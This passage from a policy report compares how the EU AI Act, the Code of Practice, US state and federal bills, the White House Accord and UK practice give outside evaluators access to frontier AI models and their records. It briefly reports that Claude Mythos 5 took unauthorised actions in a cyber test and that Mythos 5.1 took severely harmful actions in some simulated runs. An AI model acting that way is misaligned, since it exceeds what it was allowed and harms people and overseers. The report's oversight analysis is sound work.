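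A broader proposal from 2025 would take some decisions about timing away from developers. *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*, by Longpre and Appel, calls for a standard report form, legal protection, rewards for flaws beyond security, and a Disclosure Coordination Center. The centre would send each report to everyone who could help fix the flaw. For sensitive flaws, it would decide how long to wait before telling the public and handle requests for more time. This would combine Project Zero's deadlines with a neutral body, and the deadlines would have force because the researcher already has the information.

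Researchers have since built the form but apparently not the centre. FLARE-AI, which grew out of the same work, has been available as a demonstration since July 2026. Its developers also surveyed 12 existing systems for reporting flaws or incidents and found that only three accepted anonymous reports and nine allowed public disclosure. By default, FLARE-AI doesn't store the reports, so there is no central collection of unfixed flaws to steal.

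An existing body could do some of the centre's work. Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms* explains that FLARE-AI can send reports to the CERT Coordination Center, which has long coordinated responses to software flaws. CERT's experts review each report and, if they think it warrants action, arrange disclosure with the companies affected.

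Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre (2026) report in *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* that the demonstration delivered reports to only a few organisations at its launch. They estimate that without such a system, a researcher could spend a day or more filling in forms to warn a dozen organisations about one flaw.

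## Laws on outside access

Outside evaluators have so far depended on the developer's consent for nearly all their access. Lawmakers have begun to change this. The European Union lets a public authority demand access to a model, while American lawmakers have mostly preferred to make developers hire outside evaluators. The British government still needs the developer's consent.

### The European Commission's powers

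The EU's AI Act has placed duties on developers of general-purpose models since August 2025, but the European Commission could enforce them only from 2 August 2026 and relied on voluntary cooperation until then. According to The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic*, OpenAI offered the Commission access to its GPT-5.5 Cyber model in May 2026, but four or five meetings with Anthropic about Mythos had not led to access.

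Article 91 of the Act now lets the Commission request the documents a developer has to keep and any other information it needs to check compliance. Under Article 92, the Commission can evaluate the model itself if the answers are insufficient, or to investigate a systemic risk, the Act's term for large-scale harm from the most capable models. A scientific panel can prompt such an investigation with a formal alert. The panel has 60 independent experts, according to the Brussels Times' *EU's landmark AI Act imposes sweeping controls on tech giants*.

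According to the European Commission's *Article 92* page, the Commission may appoint independent experts to carry out an evaluation. They work on its behalf, so a university or nonprofit gains no right of its own to see a model.

Article 92 mentions access through APIs and "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code", but not weights. According to Digital Watch's *European Commission consultation closes on draft AI Act procedure rules*, the Commission's draft procedural rules listed model weights as a possible form of access, along with internal access, source code and the infrastructure that hosts the model. Each decision would have to specify the technical means, components and conditions, so the Commission could ask for a version without refusals instead of accepting whichever version the developer chose to send.

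Neither article gives the developer a right to redact what it sends to the Commission. A developer that refuses access, or supplies incomplete or misleading information, risks a fine (Lawfare, *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*). The maximum is 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). But the developer still finds and assembles the documents, and the Commission can't ask for a test it doesn't know about. The Commission has launched a tool for whistleblowers, which might help it learn of such tests.

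Article 78 requires the Commission and everyone else who helps to apply the Act to protect trade secrets and source code. They may request only data that is strictly necessary, must secure it properly, and must delete it once they no longer need it. These rules are a reasonable safeguard for documents but a weaker one for weights, since deletion can't undo a theft. The Commission can avoid the problem by using an API. When a journalist asked in May how the Commission would protect a model it received, its spokesman said only that it would take the necessary precautions.

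It is less clear whether the Commission can evaluate models before release. Stan writes that it can. Article 92 sets no date, but Article 2 excludes research, testing and development that take place before a model reaches the market, so a developer could dispute a demand for a model it hasn't released. The Commission might never be able to demand access to the main model in the Hugging Face attack, because OpenAI never intended to release it.

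So far the Commission has publicly used only its power to request information. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates the first requests to 24 August 2026, but Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August. According to Mondaq, one set of requests covered safety, security, independent external evaluations and the monitoring of models after release. The Commission didn't name the recipients, but Executive Vice-President Henna Virkkunen reportedly confirmed that they included developers of some of the most advanced models. The Commission may have asked what outside evaluators saw without requesting the material itself, so these requests don't yet show how it would handle a dangerous transcript.

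### "Appropriate" access in the Code of Practice

The Code of Practice for general-purpose AI commits developers who sign it to admit independent evaluators, which the AI Act itself doesn't require. The Code is voluntary, and developers can follow it to show that they meet the Act's duties. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed it in 2025, and Meta declined.

Signatories agree to have qualified independent evaluators test models that pose systemic risks. A signatory can skip the outside test if the model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or if it looked early for qualified evaluators and couldn't find any. Only a few dozen such organisations exist worldwide, so developers could use the second exception fairly often.

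The Code calls for "appropriate" access, information and time. Charnock and colleagues explain that "appropriate" can mean best practice, the state of the art or something more innovative, and they match these standards to their three access levels. The Code doesn't specify what any of the standards requires, so it leaves open whether an evaluator of a new model should see activations and whether the developer may screen test transcripts first. A developer could offer three weeks of queries and edited transcripts as best practice, leaving the Commission to decide whether to object.

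The Code is more specific about models already on the market. Signatories agree to give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to the most capable version of a model, its chains of thought, and the version with the fewest safeguards. They may not train on the evaluators' questions without permission. They may not retaliate against evaluators who test in good faith and follow the developer's disclosure procedure. That procedure can't delay publication by more than 30 business days unless a longer wait is exceptionally necessary, for example because publishing the findings would materially increase a systemic risk.

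This limits publication review much more than the contract terms OpenAI published in November 2025 did, which required written approval and set no deadline. The developer still selects the evaluators, under criteria it writes and publishes. The rules also apply only once the public is already using the model.

The Commission's AI Office, which enforces these rules, is still working out some of the missing details. It has published a report on a workshop about evaluators' qualifications and independence (European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*). For another workshop, it asked experts for advice on embedded evaluations (European Commission's *Call for participants*).

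### California, New York and Illinois

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, deals mainly with what developers publish and report. A large developer must publish a safety framework and, with each new model, a report describing how far outside evaluators took part, though it doesn't have to use any. It must also send the state regular summaries of its assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. Those summaries are exempt from the state's public records law. The law doesn't give the state or outside evaluators a right to query a model or read a transcript.

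SB 53 lets developers redact published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. The developer must keep the original text for five years and, as far as those concerns allow, describe the character of each redaction and the reason for it. Readers can then at least see that something is missing. But these rules apply only to documents the law requires, and they don't cover topics that a developer leaves out of its report entirely.

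The law also requires developers to report "critical safety incidents", which it defines narrowly. Goyal and colleagues point out that the Hugging Face attack didn't trigger this duty, because the definition centres on death, injury and catastrophic risk from behaviour outside a test. Everything the public and METR learned about the attack came from voluntary disclosures by OpenAI and Hugging Face.

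New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, closely follows the California law and also relies on publication and reports to the state.

MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* reports that Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026. From 1 January 2028, the law will require developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to commission independent compliance audits each year and publish summaries. A compliance audit checks whether a company does what it has promised, so the auditor needs internal records more than access to the model. A company could therefore pass by following a weak safety framework.

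The developer will commission the audit, and the public will see a summary. Much will depend on how the developer and the auditor arrange access. According to MINT Research, Carly Tryens of AVERI argues that laws of this kind require audits to be secure and private but give little guidance on how to achieve this.

California's legislature has also considered two bills about evaluators. As introduced in 2025, SB 813 would have let state-approved private bodies certify AI models and given certified developers some protection in lawsuits. AB 1405 would have created a public register of people who audit AI systems and a way to report their misconduct. Both bills dealt more with who may act as an evaluator than with what developers must show evaluators.

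### The FRONTIER Act

The federal bill with the most detailed access rules is the *FRONTIER Act* (H.R. 9925), which Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives with four colleagues in July 2026. A large developer, with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion spent on AI development over three years, would have to hire an outside evaluator every year to check whether it follows its own safety framework. A very large developer, with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in spending, would also have to hire a verifier licensed by the Commerce Department to judge whether the framework is good enough. This is close to what Freedman and Hadfield want.

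The outside evaluator would get timely access to all materials, records, staff and systems "reasonably necessary" for the audit. The developer could require the evaluator to work on its premises, and could forbid notes and copies. METR and Transluce accepted much the same conditions by contract.

The licensed verifier would have stronger rights. A developer would have to give it "unredacted materials" on request, which would nearly bar the largest companies from reviewing the materials first. The equivalent clause for the annual audit requires unredacted versions only of documents the developer has published. A developer might argue that it could screen everything else, though the phrase "all materials" makes that argument difficult.

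Neither clause mentions model weights. "Systems" could include a running model, and a verifier could argue that it needs activations or a version without safeguards. The developer could reply that these aren't reasonably necessary, and the bill doesn't name anyone to settle such a dispute quickly. The federal government and states that opt in could sue for up to $1 million per violation per day. The verifier would also have to describe any material limit on its access in its report, much as Transluce will.

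The bill also covers models that a company uses only internally. The Commerce Department could order an extra assessment at any time after a serious incident. If the bill had been law in July 2026, OpenAI might have had to give a verifier access to unredacted records, instead of choosing whom to invite and which dates to cover.

Under the bill, the verifier would send its report to the government and the developer at the same time, so the developer couldn't tone it down before officials read it. The developer would have 30 days to publish a redacted version. It could remove trade secrets, personal information, and details that affect cybersecurity, public safety, national security or its own methods for preventing harm, but only as far as reasonably necessary. It would have to describe and justify each redaction. If federal officials or a participating state's attorney general thought a redaction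 too broad, they could ask the Commerce Department to review it, and the department could read the original text in private. The verifier and the public could not request this review.

The bill's rules for the annual audit are less clear. The developer would receive the audit report first and send officials a redacted copy, but another clause would require it to send the Commerce Department an unredacted copy of anything it redacts for publication. If Congress takes up the bill again, it should specify which clause prevails.

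Verifiers' reports and supporting materials would be exempt from freedom of information requests once the government had them, and developers could bind verifiers to confidentiality. The bill requires these rules to be "narrowly tailored" to protect trade secrets and confidential business information. The rules for the annual audit may also protect public safety and national security. It seems odd to leave out those reasons for verifiers, who would see more than auditors. A dangerous biology transcript would probably count as confidential business information anyway, but most people would want it kept secret for safety reasons.

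A licensed verifier would also be immune from most lawsuits over a catastrophe involving a model it had assessed, but not from those over death or serious injury caused by wilful misconduct. The clause seems meant to protect verifiers who miss a danger, but it might also cover one whose carelessness let dangerous material leak. Developers could presumably still sue for breach of confidentiality. Victims might have no claim, which would weaken the verifier's incentive to handle the files carefully.

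The penalties are large for a small company but modest for a very large one. For a developer with $50 billion in annual revenue, the European maximum would be $1.5 billion. At $1 million a day for a single violation, penalties under the FRONTIER Act would take more than four years to reach that amount.

The FRONTIER Act is not law. The House referred the bill to two committees on 23 July, the day its sponsors introduced it, and LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) page lists no later action. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Trahan was reworking the bill by 1 December and might proceed without Obernolte, who had not agreed to the changes. Her version may have better prospects because Democrats won both chambers in November, but the bill expires with the current Congress in early January and would have to be reintroduced. If it were enacted,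 the largest developers would not have to hire a verifier until at least a year after the first one was licensed.

The revision could also determine what happens to the state laws. The original bill would stop states from imposing their own duties on transparency, audits and incident reporting for catastrophic risks. Rep. Trahan's office's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) lists the California, New York and Illinois laws as targets. Under that version, Illinois could have lost its audits before the first one took place. Lau and colleagues cite a Politico report that the new version would override only state laws that are less strict.

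A 2025 Senate bill by Republican Josh Hawley and Democrat Richard Blumenthal would give the government a more direct role than the FRONTIER Act, under which companies would hire the people who examine them. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* reports that the bill would require developers above a threshold of computing power to submit their models to an Energy Department programme for testing before release.

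### Voluntary promises in Washington

The Trump administration has relied on agreements instead. In 2026, Trump signed an executive order setting up voluntary federal reviews of new frontier models, according to ArcaMax. On 29 September, he and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The accord covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee, the Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026).

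Trump called the accord "morally binding", but nobody can enforce it in court, so an outside evaluator who asks for unredacted transcripts under the accord has no legal remedy if the company refuses. The accord could still have some effect, because a company that has publicly promised an outside audit will find it awkward not to have one. But because the promise is voluntary, a company can decide for itself what is enough, as OpenAI did with its November agreements with evaluators, which it links to the accord.

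### Claude Mythos 5.1 and the British institute

The UK AI Security Institute has probably tested more frontier models than any other government body, but it has no legal power to demand access to them. In September 2026, Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 without letting the institute test it first. *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026) cites a Financial Times report that the decision caused concern in the institute and elsewhere in the British government.

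Anthropic and the institute had worked together closely. Anthropic said in September 2025 that government researchers had received its systems at several stages of development, along with non-public configurations and internal security information. The researchers' findings led Anthropic to change its safeguards. The institute had also tested the previous model, Mythos 5, although Anthropic had restricted it to selected American organisations after a US government review.

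The Cabinet Office told the Financial Times that the institute "continues to collaborate closely with industry partners, including Anthropic". Anthropic says it is working to expand access to Mythos 5.1, which only selected American organisations can use. Neither has said whether the institute will get the model later, and Ticong found no explanation of why Anthropic treated Mythos 5.1 differently from Mythos 5.

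There are at least two plausible explanations for the delay. Mythos 5 took most of the unauthorised actions in the institute's cyber test that summer, and Anthropic may not have been ready to resume the external cyber evaluations it had paused. American restrictions on who may use the model may also have contributed. If Anthropic was worried about containment, it had a reasonable motive for delay, but it could have offered the institute a narrower test without internet access.

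The institute lost the chance to find faults that Anthropic could have fixed before launch. In Anthropic's simulations, Mythos 5.1 took severely harmful actions in about 30% of runs, down from roughly 80% for Mythos 5. Anthropic cautioned that the test doesn't predict behaviour in the real world. An outside check of the improvement would have been valuable, because readers otherwise have only Anthropic's figures.

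The institute can still test Claude Fable 5.1, the generally available version, which has the same underlying model as Mythos. But Fable blocks some of the cybersecurity and biology work that Mythos does for vetted researchers, so its refusals could hide the abilities the institute most wants to measure.

A British law modelled on the EU's might not have solved the problem, because the AI Act applies to models that a developer puts on the European market, and Anthropic had offered Mythos 5.1 only to American organisations. The Commission might argue that Fable and Mythos are one model with different safeguards, and demand the less restricted version because Fable is sold in Europe. Until somebody tests that argument, a developer may be able to keep the most dangerous version of a model from a foreign regulator by not selling that version in the regulator's market.

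### Access and redaction compared

| Law or promise | Access to models | Access to records | What the developer may redact |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, enforceable since August 2026 | The Commission and experts it appoints, through an API, source code or other technical means | The Commission, on request | No stated right to redact what it sends to the Commission |
| EU Code of Practice, voluntary | Independent evaluators: "appropriate" access before launch, and the least restricted version afterwards | "Appropriate" information, with no rule on screening | After launch, it can delay evaluators' findings, normally by no more than 30 business days |
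| California SB 53, in force | None | The state gets risk summaries and incident reports | Trade secrets and security-related details in published documents, with reasons |
| New York RAISE Act, from January 2027 | None | The state gets incident reports | Much the same as in California |
| Illinois SB 315, audits from 2028 | Not the main purpose of a compliance audit | An outside evaluator, once a year | It has to publish only a summary of the audit |
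| FRONTIER Act, annual audit (not passed) | "Systems" that the audit reasonably requires | An outside evaluator, on the developer's premises if it insists | Trade secrets, security-related details and its methods for preventing harm, with reasons |
| FRONTIER Act, licensed verifier (not passed) | "Systems" that the assessment reasonably requires, including those in internal use | The verifier, unredacted; the government can also ask for the supporting materials | The same and personal information, in the public version only; officials can challenge the cuts |
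| White House Accord, voluntary | Up to each company | An outside evaluator, on terms the company accepts | Up to each company |
| United Kingdom, no statute | The AI Security Institute, if the developer agrees | The same | Whatever the two sides agree |
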